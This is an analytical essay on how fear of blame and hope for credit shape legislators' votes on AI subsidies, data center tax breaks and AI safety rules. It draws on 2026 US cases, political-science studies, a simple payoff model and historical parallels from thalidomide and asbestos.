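# How reputation shapes politicians' support for AI and for limits on it

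## What legislators decide about AI, and who judges them for it

Governments both help the artificial intelligence (AI) industry and restrict it, often in the same year and with the same legislators voting. They give tax breaks to companies that build data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, and they write safety rules for the companies that develop the models. Each choice affects how others judge the politician who makes it. Politicians may be blamed for backing the technology if it later does harm, or for obstructing it if the jobs or medical advances go elsewhere. Political scientists have long argued that such judgments steer politicians. Mayhew (2004), in *Congress*, argued that legislators mainly want reelection, and that this aim shapes both their behavior and the policy they make.

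The Illinois legislature faced both kinds of decision in the spring of 2026. In late May it passed a bill that places safety duties on AI developers and would make Illinois the third state to regulate frontier models, the most capable AI systems, as Schweikert (2026) reported in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Developers must manage risk under a formal scheme, publish reports on new models, undergo audits and report incidents, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig in *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Most of the obligations fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and many begin only in 2028.

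In the same session, Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, tried to pause state tax incentives for new data centers. That effort stalled, partly because trade unions opposed it, Axios reported in *Illinois regulates AI safety but not data centers* (2026). The POWER Act, a broader bill on data centers' energy and water use, also failed.

A member of the Illinois House who votes for the safety bill imposes almost nothing on constituents, since the heaviest duties fall on a few very large companies with headquarters in other states. The political risk comes from super PACs, which are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Axios reported that AI super PACs were spending tens of millions of dollars that year on attack ads against candidates they saw as unfriendly. Voting against the bill also carries little political risk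 until an AI system does serious damage, after which any opponent can look up the roll call and use the vote against the member.

Neither side of the tax break debate is comparably safe. Members who want to keep the break must answer to residents whose electricity bills are climbing, in a state with at least 222 data centers, while those who want to pause it must answer to the building trades and to an industry that credits the program with nearly $16 billion of investment since 2019. In November 2026, Sharon Chung, a Democrat who represents parts of Bloomington-Normal, was asked how she weighed the political risk. She called data centers a difficult topic to navigate, according to NPR Illinois' *Rep. Sharon Chung seeks compromise on state data center regulations* (2026). She said that a statewide moratorium had never been an option, wanted more protection for electricity customers, and did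 not say whether she supported the POWER Act as it stood. Her careful answer offends nobody very much, though it may also be exactly what she thinks.

Rather than keep waiting, Pritzker had already paused the data center tax credits by order in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Joins Ohio in Ordering Pause on Data Center Tax Credits* (2026). Talks on the POWER Act broke down again in the fall. When reporters asked the bill's House sponsor, Robyn Gabel, what was still outstanding, she replied "everything," according to CBS News' *Data center inaction*.

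### Reputation, belief and interest

A reputational incentive is a reason for a politician to take or avoid a position because of how others will judge them for it, whatever they believe. The Illinois member has other reasons too. She may think that a powerful model could help someone build a weapon, and vote for safety duties to her own disadvantage. Or she may be influenced by material interests such as campaign donations, construction work in her district, or property tax for its schools.

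A rough way to separate these motives is to suppose that nobody would ever learn how the legislator voted. Her beliefs and the effect on jobs would give her the same reasons to vote as before, but the reputational incentive would vanish. Donations are harder to classify, because donors also have to see the vote and because campaigns spend much of the money on advertising to build the candidate's reputation.

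Politicians mix these reasons, sometimes in the same explanation. In 2026 the city of Kokomo, Indiana, told the developer Digital Realty that its data center campus would get no local tax abatement. Mayor Tyler Moore told reporters that residents did not want their taxes to subsidize data centers, and that the projects create too few permanent jobs to justify the break. Indiana Public Media's *Several Indiana cities sour on local tax breaks for data centers* (2026) adds that the city expects $44 million to $55 million a year in property tax from the campus once it is complete in 2033. Moore's first reason is about how residents would judge him, or at least what they want, and his second is about the city's material interest. Both favored refusing the abatement, so the decision doesn't show which mattered more.

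### Who does the judging

Kingdon's *Congressmen's Voting Decisions*, based on long interviews with members of the US House, lists those who influence their votes: constituents, fellow members, party and committee leaders, interest groups, the administration, staff and the mass media. For AI, five audiences matter most, and each can reward and punish legislators in different ways.

Voters can remove politicians, as they did in Georgia in November 2025, when they replaced two Republican members of the commission that regulates the state's utilities amid anger about data centers and power bills (Fortune, 2026). They can also bypass politicians through ballot questions. In November 2026, Ohio voters passed all 21 local ballot questions that restricted or blocked data centers, according to WVXU's *Data center action one question facing Ohio lawmakers during lame duck* (2026). But voters can only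 judge the work they notice, and they miss most of what legislators do. The working paper *Credit Claiming and Accountability* (2025) found that Americans respond well when legislators claim credit for achievements, but that few of those claims reach them.

Party leaders notice much more. *Parties as Procedural Coalitions in Congress* (Jenkins, Crespin and Carson, 2003) lists what House leaders can give or take away: good committee seats, a favorable place on the legislative calendar and, at the extreme, membership of the party's caucus. Leaders also let members defect when their constituents demand it and the vote is not close. President Trump, who strongly supports data centers, gave Republicans that kind of permission in 2026, telling reporters, "If a Republican's against the data center, that's OK with me" (Washington Examiner, *GOP gives candidates room to break on data centers*). But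 he also described opponents of data center expansion as "backwards and poor" while Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, was campaigning for a one-year pause, the news outlet NOTUS reported in *Trump’s Call to ‘Let Data Reign’ Clashes with Republicans’ Caution*.

Legislators' colleagues decide whom to trust on a technical subject and whom to promote. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who used to develop video games, led House Republicans' work on AI and became their policy chair in 2026. His predecessor, Kevin Hern, endorsed him and cited his grasp of AI, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Are Riding the AI Wave to Stardom*. When Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who reportedly plans to run for a leadership post, joined Obernolte on an AI safety bill, some fellow Democrats criticized her because the draft could have limited states' power to regulate AI.

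Donors and outside groups can fund a candidate's campaign or attacks on it. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, made AI regulation central to his run for Congress. In June 2026 he lost a Democratic primary in which super PACs backed by the AI industry spent millions of dollars both for and against him.

Press coverage makes politicians better known, which is why a new and frightening technology attracts what the Democratic consultant Eddie Vale, speaking to NOTUS, called "ambitious politicians who love to go running towards the light." It also preserves what they said earlier. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reports that in Ohio, Sherrod Brown spent millions on ads that called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and drew on Husted's years of courting the industry as lieutenant governor.

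### Support and limits

Support here means decisions that commit public resources to AI or make official procedures easier for it, such as research grants, government purchases of AI systems, faster permits and tax breaks. Pennsylvania exempts qualifying data centers from its 6% sales and use tax on computer equipment, and Governor Josh Shapiro set up a fast track for state permits in November 2024. In 2025 he declared the state "all in on AI," according to WPSU's *What to know about Pennsylvania’s data center tax exemption* (2026).

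Limits are decisions that restrict what AI companies may do or hold them responsible for the results. The Illinois act imposes safety duties. Liability rules let injured people sue, and a bill by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley would move toward this by classifying AI systems as products. The strictest limits are bans. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. He was the first prominent American politician to call for such a ban outright, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

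Preemption, a federal rule that stops states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject, fits awkwardly on this list because it settles who may set limits. A preemption bill with strict federal duties could tighten the rules overall, and one with no duties would loosen them, so a legislator's vote on preemption is hard to interpret without knowing what comes with it. In Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026), Joel Thayer, who runs a technology policy group in Washington, complained that critics call such proposals "a gift to big tech" before anyone discusses their scope.

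A politician can support AI and also favor limits on it, as Shapiro did. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by August 2026 he was presenting new restrictions on data centers, including a greater say for local governments. In Congress, only 14 of the 43 data center bills that Tech Policy Press counted proposed new regulation.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and the heads of the leading AI companies signed it. In 2025 politicians fought over state AI laws. The Senate voted 99–1 in July to drop a ten-year ban on enforcing them from a budget bill, and in December Trump issued an order that threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws his administration found onerous. Democrats won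 both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026.

### Reading motive from a vote

Roll calls record how legislators voted but not why, so a member who votes for an AI safety bill out of fear of a catastrophe is listed the same way as one who votes for it because of a poll.

Scholars of Congress faced this problem long before AI, when they debated whether parties influence votes or members of a party simply agree with each other. Krehbiel (1993), in *Where's the Party?*, counted party behavior as significant only if it was independent of members' own preferences, and he rarely found any that was. By the same standard, a reputational incentive has an effect only if the legislator would otherwise have acted differently, and no one can observe what she would have done without it.

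Jenkins and colleagues tried to get around this by studying departing members of Congress. They assumed that members seeking reelection weigh personal preferences, party pressure and constituents, that those running for higher office no longer weigh their old constituents, and that retiring members follow only personal preferences. They compared how far members' voting shifted between the closing months of successive Congresses from 1975 to 1998. Party influence showed up mainly in procedural votes, which the public hardly follows, and almost only in the majority party. This matters for AI because the final votes that journalists report are not where party leaders press hardest. Wisconsin's data center tax exemption, for instance, became law in 2023 as item 12 of a 14-item budget motion that also covered private schools and dental care. *How Wisconsin's data center tax break came to be*,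 published by Isthmus, traces that history in detail.

Researchers have few departing members to study on AI. The conservative magazine City Journal pointed out that Thom Tillis, the one senator on the losing side of the 99–1 vote, announced at about the same time that he would not run again. His vote fits the theory, but it is only one case.

Asking politicians directly about their motives helps little, since admitting to political calculation is damaging. When NOTUS asked Obernolte whether AI had helped his career, he said he hadn't "really thought about it." Trahan denied thinking about the work as good politics, then added that good politics means "being responsive to the people you represent." She has a point, since on one view of the job, legislators should follow public opinion.

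Three kinds of evidence help, though none settles a case. One is a gap between what politicians say in private and what they say in public. In December 2025 the Republican strategist Chapin Fay sent the party's congressional leaders a memo, obtained by NOTUS, that warned against "tying ourselves to a historically unpopular tech industry." In the passages NOTUS published, Fay argues from how voters would react and advises politicians on what to signal. The memo is good evidence that the incentive existed, but weaker evidence that any particular member acted on it. Private statements can also be tailored to their audience. Axios reported that the Senate Republicans' campaign arm privately warned AI companies in 2026 that a Husted defeat could weaken support for data centers nationwide. A committee that needs money to save a seat has a strong incentive to give a rich industry that warning.

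Another clue is that both candidates for governor of Wisconsin in 2026 changed their positions on data centers. In late 2025 both were praising them. David Crowley, the Democrat, hoped his state would become a hub for "the entire globe," and Tom Tiffany, the Republican, voted in Congress to speed up their permits. By October 2026 both wanted to end the tax exemption, and Tiffany was mocking Crowley for coming around only "last week." The shift looks like politics, although spending forecasts had also grown to almost $40 billion by 2028, which made the exemption far more expensive than anyone had known in 2023.

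Other reversals came with better reasons. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had welcomed data centers, froze new grid connections in August 2026 after requests passed five times the grid's record peak. Randy Figg, a county council member in Indiana, told Indiana Public Media that he regretted voting for Amazon's tax package in 2024. Officials had told him that the company would otherwise walk away, which he no longer believes, and the abatements cost the county $38 million in the first half of 2026. Figg learned from the deal, but he did so at a time when his new view was popular.

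Timing is the third clue, and older research on trade votes has measured its effect. US senators serve six-year terms, and a third of them face election every two years, so researchers can compare how senators who are close to an election and those who are not vote on the same bill. *Policymakers' Horizon and Trade Reforms* (Conconi, Facchini and Zanardi, 2014) did this for votes on trade liberalization between 1973 and 2005. Senators in the last two years of a term were about 10 percentage points less likely to support it than their colleagues, and individual senators became less likely to support it as their own elections approached. The effect disappeared among senators who were retiring or held very safe seats. This last result makes the study persuasive, since a sincere change of mind should not depend on whether a senator is running again.

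Nobody can yet repeat the exercise for AI, because there have been too few recorded votes, and single cases are hard to interpret. In September 2026, two months before the midterms, the Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune were working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill about catastrophic risks from AI, including biological and nuclear threats, according to Semafor. People close to the talks called it the only realistic chance of an AI safety law before the election. They also said, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the main impetus was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who had warned that the race to build self-improving models might end in human extinction. The new information coincided with an approaching election, so their effects are hard to separate. Cruz had won a six-year term in 2024 and Thune in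 2022, so neither faced voters that November, though their party's majority was at stake.

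## Why blame for harm can outweigh credit for benefits

Politicians who back a new technology may earn both credit and blame, and many political scientists expect the blame to weigh more. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. Weaver attributed this to negativity bias, voters' tendency to react more strongly to actual or potential losses than to gains.

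Applied to AI, the argument starts from the premise that voters weigh a harm more heavily than a benefit of the same size. Some of the harms AI may do would be vivid, and voters could trace them to a particular politician's decision. Most of the benefits would reach many people in small amounts, through products that nobody associates with a legislator. On this argument, a politician who wants to stay in office should avoid close association with AI, even if it will probably do far more good than harm.

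### How voters trace an outcome to a politician

R. Douglas Arnold set out the standard account of traceability in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990). Voters can hold a member of Congress responsible for an effect only if they notice it, connect it to a government action, and connect that action to something the member visibly did.

Suppose a state buys an AI system to screen benefit claims, and the system wrongly cuts off a few thousand people. Reporters can find the victims, the contract and the roll-call vote that funded it. If the system instead works well and saves each taxpayer four dollars a year, hardly anyone will notice, and those who do will not connect the savings to their representative.

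Credit also depends on voters linking an outcome to a politician. Mayhew argued in his 1974 book on Congress that members claim credit by persuading voters that they personally caused a benefit. One member out of 435 cannot plausibly do this for national economic growth, so members prefer benefits that go to a particular place or group, such as a grant or a new building. Similarly, a governor can claim credit more easily for a new data center than for a general rise in productivity. When members cannot credibly claim to have delivered anything, they can still take credit for holding the right view, which is how Twight (1991), in *From Claiming Credit to Avoiding Blame*, summarizes Mayhew's idea of position-taking.

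But sometimes the benefits are concentrated and the harms are thinly spread. As Twight points out, politicians can openly claim credit for a policy whose total losses exceed its gains, provided that the winners each gain a lot and the losers each lose a little. Trade barriers are the usual example, because the protected industry lobbies and the customers who pay slightly more do not. Some effects of AI could follow that pattern. A gradual loss of privacy, or slightly lower wages across a whole occupation, might never anger any group enough to worry politicians.

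### What politicians do to escape blame

Hinterleitner and Sager (2016), in *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance*, describe four steps from a policy to an election. Politicians enact the policy, voters judge its effects, voters decide who is responsible, and then they vote. Politicians who want to avoid blame try to change how voters judge the effects or whom they hold responsible. They can do this before anything has gone wrong or afterwards. Hinterleitner and Sager compare the first approach to Machiavelli's fox, which recognizes traps, and the second to his lion, which frightens wolves.

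Weaver listed several strategies that politicians use, including agenda limitation, which means keeping a divisive question from coming up for decision. In Switzerland, where integration with the European Union is a sensitive subject, officials increasingly make international agreements behind closed doors and adapt national law only indirectly, according to research that Hinterleitner and Sager cite.

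Politicians can also avoid blame by handing a decision to somebody else. Weaver (2013), in *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*, gives the example of the commissions that chose which American military bases to close. Congress could only accept or reject each list as a whole, so no member had to vote to close a particular base. But such commissions fail more often than they succeed. The Bowles-Simpson commission on the federal deficit did not get the large majority of its own members it needed to formally submit its recommendations to Congress. Weaver thinks commissions work best when the parties roughly agree on the substance and need protection from angry voters, which is a narrower use than politicians tend to hope for.

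Scapegoating means blaming another person or body for the outcome. Jumping on the bandwagon means switching to the popular side once it is clear which side that is. The two candidates for governor of Wisconsin who turned against the data center tax exemption in 2026 may have done this.

These habits affect policy even when nothing goes wrong. Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians give up discretion they could have used to win credit. For example, a legislature that votes on every benefit increase can take credit for each one, but it also takes the blame when an increase is too small. Adjusting benefits automatically for inflation removes both the credit and the blame. Politicians may not give up this discretion for good, however. Weaver noted in 2013 that Swedish and German politicians softened automatic pension cuts as elections approached.

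Hinterleitner and Sager argue that how much politicians need to avoid blame depends on the threat they perceive, so those who think their position is very safe may accept an unpopular policy calmly. In the research on trade votes, senators with very safe seats behaved this way.

### Do voters punish more than they reward?

The argument depends most on the claim that voters weigh harm more heavily than benefit, which is also the easiest claim to test. In 2013 Weaver separated two tendencies that the 1986 paper had combined. Loss aversion, a finding of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, means that people are more sensitive to a loss than to an equal gain. Negativity bias in the narrower sense means that people pay more attention to negative information than to positive information. Loss aversion can hurt a politician when constituents have lost something themselves, and negativity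 bias can do so even when they have only read about a failure that did not affect them.

Experiments mostly support the claim that blame for harm can outweigh credit for benefits. *Information Valence and Evaluations of Congress and Individual Legislators* (Munis and Ashton, 2018), a working draft, reports six survey experiments with 2,242 people recruited through an online marketplace for paid tasks. Participants read about the record of Congress or of a fictional legislator over several years. They were randomly assigned to read that recent behavior had improved or worsened, and some also learned which party was involved. Participants needed less evidence to conclude that a politician had changed for the worse than for the better, and they were quicker to punish than to reward. The effect of party is unclear because the draft describes the bias as stronger against the opposing party in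 one passage and weaker in another.

Munis and Ashton also review older studies. In five experiments, psychologists found that people are quicker to conclude that someone has gotten worse than that someone has improved. Political scientists found in 1975 that economic downturns reduced the vote for the president's party, while upturns had no discernible effect.

In the survey experiments, though, participants read equal amounts of good and bad news, and punishing an imaginary legislator had no consequences for them. Real voters see only the news that reaches them, and politicians influence which news does.

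In *Risky business?*, Lee, Jensen and colleagues (2020) recorded every legislative change to old-age pensions and unemployment protection in Britain from 1946 to 2014 and in Denmark from 1957 to 2014, and coded each as a cutback or an expansion. They compared these changes with the government's average standing in opinion polls the following year, allowing for the state of the economy and the government's time in office. The table gives their estimates of the effect of one change, in percentage points of support.

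| Program | One cutback | One expansion |
|---|---|---|
| British pensions | −1.2 | +0.7 |
| British unemployment protection | −0.6 | +2.3 |
| Danish pensions | −0.4 | +0.9 |
| Danish unemployment protection | −0.1 (not significant) | −0.6 |

The cutbacks did not have the larger effects that negativity bias in voting would predict. In three of the four programs the difference in size was not statistically significant, and in British unemployment protection the expansions had the larger effect. Governments could also make up for cutbacks with expansions. A British government that cut pensions once and expanded them once in the same year suffered no clear loss of support.

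The result is a little weaker than it first appears. Lee and colleagues compared the sizes of the effects but ignored their direction. In Denmark, expansions of unemployment protection went with lower support, so there was no reward to compare with a punishment. Britain rarely expanded unemployment protection, so the large British figure depends on few events. The estimates also reflect the number of changes but not how big each one was.

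Lee and colleagues still take negativity bias seriously, and they suggest why it might not show up in the polls. Governments may make cuts through technical changes that few people notice, such as a new indexing formula, and make expansions as visible as they can, such as by sending larger checks. Voters could then dislike losses more than they like gains and still punish governments no more than they reward them, because they see fewer of the losses. The data cannot show whether this explanation is right or whether the bias that psychologists measure has little effect on votes. If Lee and colleagues are right about hidden cuts, a politician's risk depends at least as much on how easily voters can trace a loss to that politician as on how strongly they feel about it.

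This evidence applies more to AI's slow effects than to its sudden ones. A government can obscure its part in gradual job losses, much as it can obscure a pension cut, but it could hardly do so after an AI system had shut down a hospital network.

### A worked example

A simple formula shows how the premises combine. The numbers are purely illustrative and do not come from any study.

Payoff of backing AI = (chance of benefit × share of voters who trace it × size) − (chance of harm × share of voters who trace it × size × loss weight)

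Suppose AI has a 60% chance of producing a benefit of size 10, and a tenth of voters would trace the benefit to a politician who supports AI. The expected credit is 0.6 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.6. Suppose AI also has a 5% chance of causing a harm of size 20, half of voters would trace the harm to the politician, and voters weigh losses twice as heavily as gains. The expected blame is 0.05 × 0.5 × 20 × 2 = 1.0. The expected net payoff is −0.4, so the politician does better not to support AI.

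If we leave out the tracing and the loss weight to look at the same technology's effect on society, the expected benefit is 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the expected harm is 0.05 × 20 = 1. The politician loses by supporting a technology whose expected benefits are six times its expected harms.

If only a fifth of voters trace the harm to the politician, the expected blame falls to 0.4 and the net payoff rises to +0.2. The politician breaks even when 30% trace it. This is why politicians trying to avoid blame put so much effort into obscuring who decided what.

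The result also depends on the loss weight. If voters weigh losses and gains equally, as the welfare study might lead one to expect, and half of them still trace the harm, the net payoff is +0.1. It becomes negative again once the loss weight passes 1.2, so in this example even a mild negativity bias would deter the politician. Better publicity for the benefit can also make the payoff positive. If a fifth of voters trace the benefit instead of a tenth, the credit doubles to 1.2 and the payoff is +0.2, even with the original loss weight.

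Delay has a similar effect to concealment. Suppose that the harm, if it comes, has only a one in four chance of arriving while the politician is still in office. The expected blame falls from 1.0 to 0.25 and the payoff becomes +0.35, although the danger to society is unchanged.

The formula gives a politician who does not back AI a payoff of zero, though such a politician may also be blamed for slowing growth. It also fails for the largest harms, because a disaster that killed everyone would be the worst possible outcome but would leave no voters to punish anyone.

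### Thalidomide and the regulator's two errors

Officials who decide whether the public may use a new product can err by approving something harmful or by blocking something useful. The history of American drug regulation shows how differently people treat these errors.

In the late 1950s doctors in Europe and elsewhere began prescribing thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects, mostly of the limbs, in more than 10,000 babies by the usual estimate. An American company applied in 1960 to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), repeatedly asked for better evidence of safety and did not approve it. The company withdrew its application after doctors abroad linked the drug to the defects. In 1962 President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal, and Congress passed a law that required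 companies to prove that a drug works before selling it.

Officials usually face less blame for delaying a useful drug than for approving a harmful one. When patients die because a useful drug is still under review, their families usually blame the disease, and often nobody can tell which patients the drug would have saved. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, complained that he could not find one case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug, while hearings that criticized its approvals were too numerous to count. Officials who want to avoid criticism therefore have a reason to ask for another study. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law tightening drug approval had cut the number of new drugs reaching the market by more than half, though other researchers disputed how much of the fall was due to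 the law.

The bias toward blocking weakens when the people harmed by delay know that it is harming them. In October 1988 AIDS activists besieged the FDA's offices in Maryland and demanded faster access to experimental drugs. They were dying of a known disease and could name the treatments they were waiting for, so they could trace the delay to an agency and its officials. By 1992 the FDA had created a faster route to approval for drugs against serious illnesses.

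### Congress and asbestos

If politicians always feared blame for harm, they would stop supporting a product soon after learning it was dangerous. Twight tested this idea against American policy on asbestos, a fire-resistant fibrous mineral, from the 1920s to the 1980s. Asbestos causes asbestosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs, and several cancers. Illness typically appears 20 to 40 years after exposure.

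At first, when few people in government understood the danger, Congress openly supported the industry. It protected manufacturers with tariffs of 10% to 40%, and at hearings the industry's advocates passed samples around for members to admire.

By the mid-1930s, a good number of people knew that asbestos was dangerous. The Bureau of Mines told a company in 1932 that it was "one of the most dangerous dusts to which man is exposed." The Public Health Service published reports on asbestosis in 1935 and 1938, and senators at a 1936 hearing received a list of occupational diseases that included it. Twight argues that, under Weaver's theory, Congress should then have switched to avoiding blame. But Congress made no major change for about thirty years.

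Federal support continued, but more quietly. After the Second World War, the government sold most of its asbestos stockpile to private buyers without warning labels. It then subsidized new mining to refill the stockpile, although insiders acknowledged that defense needs had been met and that the purpose was to help the industry. The Bureau of Mines yearbook promoted asbestos products and did not use the word "asbestosis" until 1964. About 4.5 million people had worked with asbestos in wartime shipyards without any warning, and the Navy first required caution signs in 1973.

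Twight argues that politicians choose between claiming credit and avoiding blame depending on whether voters can find out about the harm. While the facts are obscure, politicians can keep serving the industry and privately claim credit with it, so they have a reason to keep the facts obscure. They try to avoid blame only when they can no longer control what the public knows.

For asbestos, that happened around 1970. Scientists had drawn worldwide attention to the danger at a 1964 conference in New York. People who had worked in shipyards during the war were falling ill, and many sued. By 1978 half of Americans knew that asbestos was harmful. Between 1970 and 1976 Congress passed several laws that gave federal agencies power over such hazards, which also allowed Congress to blame those agencies.

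The new rules protected people less than they appeared to. The 1972 workplace limit of 5 fibers per cubic centimeter of air allowed a worker to inhale 30 to 50 million fibers a day, because a worker breathes in 6 to 10 million cubic centimeters of air during a shift. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned "visible emissions" from asbestos factories, although fibers too small to see also cause disease. It restricted sprayed asbestos in 1973 but allowed decorative spraying until 1978.

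Congress's response to asbestos in hairdryers in 1979 is an example of scapegoating. A television station had hairdryers tested and found asbestos in one in five. The Consumer Product Safety Commission already had a report that listed hairdryers among products containing asbestos, but had initially chosen not to pursue the matter. Congress did nothing until the station broadcast its results, after which members summoned the commission's chairman to a hearing and berated the agency.

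By the mid-1980s, supporting the asbestos industry had become politically dangerous. Congress ordered strict rules for schools in 1986, and in 1989 the EPA announced a ban on most asbestos products. A federal appeals court largely overturned the ban two years later. Critics said both measures cost far too much for the lives they would save. Twight wrote that the incentives in such cases encourage regulation that is "first late, then inadequate, and finally perhaps excessive."

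This is only one case, and it is hard to refute Twight's theory with it because a law that protects asbestos victims can count as either avoiding blame or claiming credit with the victims. Twight concedes that the label is a matter of choice. The Navy and the Bureau of Mines also did much of the concealing, and most members of Congress probably knew nothing about asbestos in the 1950s, so they could not have feared blame for its dangers. Still, the long delay counts against the idea that fear of blame makes politicians cautious early.

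Politicians could not keep the dangers of AI obscure in the same way, because the heads of the leading AI companies have publicly warned of them. But voters who have heard a general warning still have no specific injury to trace to anyone.

### Credit for prevention

The members who berated the safety commission were deflecting blame. Miller and Reeves (2021), in *Pass the buck or the buck stops here?*, tested whether this works for elected executives, such as mayors, governors and presidents. In survey experiments based on invented and real crises, they compared executives who accepted responsibility with those who shifted it to others. Accepting responsibility did more to preserve public support, because it gave people a better opinion of the executive's leadership. Executives were still better off if the crisis never happened. A legislator is in a different position, since one member of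 a large chamber can more plausibly say that someone else made the decision.

If leaders lose support in a crisis even when they handle it well, they should want to prevent crises, but voters may not reward them for doing so. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), compared presidential election results with federal spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief money after a disaster, but not for money spent on preparing for one, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of future damage. A president who cared only about votes would therefore favor relief over preparation.

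Fear of blame does not necessarily lead politicians to take precautions before a harm occurs. They can more easily distance themselves from a technology, for example by declining to appear at the opening of a data center. Precautions cost money and anger the companies that must pay for them, and if they work, voters don't see the harm they prevented.

The worked example shows when fear of blame would be strong enough for a politician to vote for a safety rule. Suppose the rule halves the chance of harm, from 5% to 2.5%. With losses weighing double, the rule is worth 0.5 to a politician who backs AI if half of voters would trace the harm to that politician, 0.2 if a fifth would, and nothing if nobody would. Any politician who expects to lose more support than that by voting for the rule has no electoral reason to do so, however much damage it would prevent.

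Kelsey did receive credit for prevention, but her case was unusual because Americans could see what the FDA had spared them from the disaster in countries that had allowed the drug. An AI safety rule might earn its sponsors similar credit if a serious accident occurred somewhere without such a rule and voters could see that the rule would have prevented it.

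## Why politicians also fear blame for holding AI back

The worked example gave politicians who do not back AI a payoff of zero, which makes caution look safer than it is. If a governor refuses a data center, the company may build it in the next state. Families whose relatives die waiting for a drug rarely blame the regulator, but a company that goes elsewhere announces its new site, and the governor's next opponent can quote the number of jobs from the press release. The company also has a reason to blame the refusal, even if it would have gone elsewhere anyway. In Indiana, fear of losing Amazon helped win Randy Figg's vote for the company's tax package.

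To add this risk to the example, suppose a politician who limits AI may lose a project of size 4, half of voters would trace the loss to the limit, and they again weigh losses double. Backing AI had an expected payoff of −0.4. Limiting it has the same payoff if the chance of losing the project is 10%, since the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.5 × 4 × 2 = 0.4. Above 10%, the politician expects to lose support either way but loses less by backing AI.

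The loss weight is the doubtful number, because people react strongly to losing what they have, and a town that never got a data center has not lost one. If voters see the missing jobs as a gain they never got, the weight falls to 1 and the chance has to reach 20%. Politicians who want to blame an opponent are therefore better off talking about jobs driven out of the state, or about a lead the country is about to lose.

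### The argument from rivalry with China

At the national level, the fear is that limits on AI would let China overtake the United States. President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House, have argued that regulation endangers America's lead (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety*). Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, 2025).

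The strongest version of the argument against limiting AI is about safety as much as prosperity. Several countries can build powerful AI, and a law in one of them restrains only the companies there. The law therefore doesn't stop the technology, but it may change which country gets it first. The first country gains a military advantage and much of the say over how everyone else uses AI. If that country is less careful than the one that passed the law, a limit meant to reduce the danger has increased it, and the legislators who voted for it gave up some of their own country's jobs and power for nothing.

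The idea that the leading country decides how the world uses a technology is older than today's AI. In a 1962 speech on space, President Kennedy said America could help keep space peaceful "only if the United States occupies a position of preeminence." General John Hyten, then the second-ranking officer in the American military, quoted the speech in 2020 in *Remarks by General John E. Hyten to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Symposium* and asked the audience to think about AI in the same way.

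The argument is weaker against rules that take developers little time, such as a duty to report accidents. It also holds only if rivals would not accept a similar limit and whoever builds the most powerful system first can control it. Many supporters of limits doubt the second condition most. Cruz worked on the bipartisan bill about catastrophic risks in September 2026, so he seems not to think that rivalry rules out every limit.

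A government can be blamed for falling behind even when it hasn't. In the 1960 presidential campaign, Kennedy accused the Eisenhower administration of letting the Soviet Union open a "missile gap" over the United States. The United States was in fact ahead in long-range missiles, but Eisenhower could not show this without revealing secret intelligence. Historians cannot say how many votes the accusation changed in a very close election.

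Voters cannot easily check who is ahead in AI either. In June 2026, 12% of Americans told Pew Research Center (2026) that the United States was more advanced than China, while 36% put China ahead, 18% called the two equal and 33% were not sure. An opponent would struggle to blame a senator for losing a lead that so few people think exists. Voters would more readily accept the charge that Washington has already let China get ahead.

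### What members of parliament say about AI and jobs

Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, found fewer warnings and calls for restriction in parliamentary debates about AI and work than we would expect if politicians feared only its harms. They collected 1,514,950 speeches given between January 2023 and April 2026 in 33 national parliaments, including those of the United States, Britain, India, Kenya and Chile. They chose countries whose official records they could recover speech by speech, so the group is broad but not a random sample.

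They first used word lists in many languages to pick out 19,411 speeches that might concern AI or automation. They then used Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro to narrow these to 5,317 that connected the technology with work, 3,076 of them directly.

The same model coded whether each speech presented AI as a threat to work, an opportunity, or both. It also coded the response that the speaker favored:

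- enabling and investing, such as help for firms, infrastructure or a national AI strategy
- regulating and restricting, such as safeguards for workers or a moratorium
- training
- compensation, such as unemployment insurance or a basic income

A speech could count toward two of these responses. The model did not receive the speaker's party, whether that party was in government, or the hypotheses. This guards against some bias, though a speech that praises "our strategy" reveals the speaker's side.

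Chueri and Törnberg compared the model's codings with 728 codings by people. The model agreed with the lead human coder on whether a speech concerned AI and work in 97.8% of 538 speeches. A second person coded 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty, and agreement there fell to 85.8%. For the finer judgments about threats and responses, the model scored between 0.83 and 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

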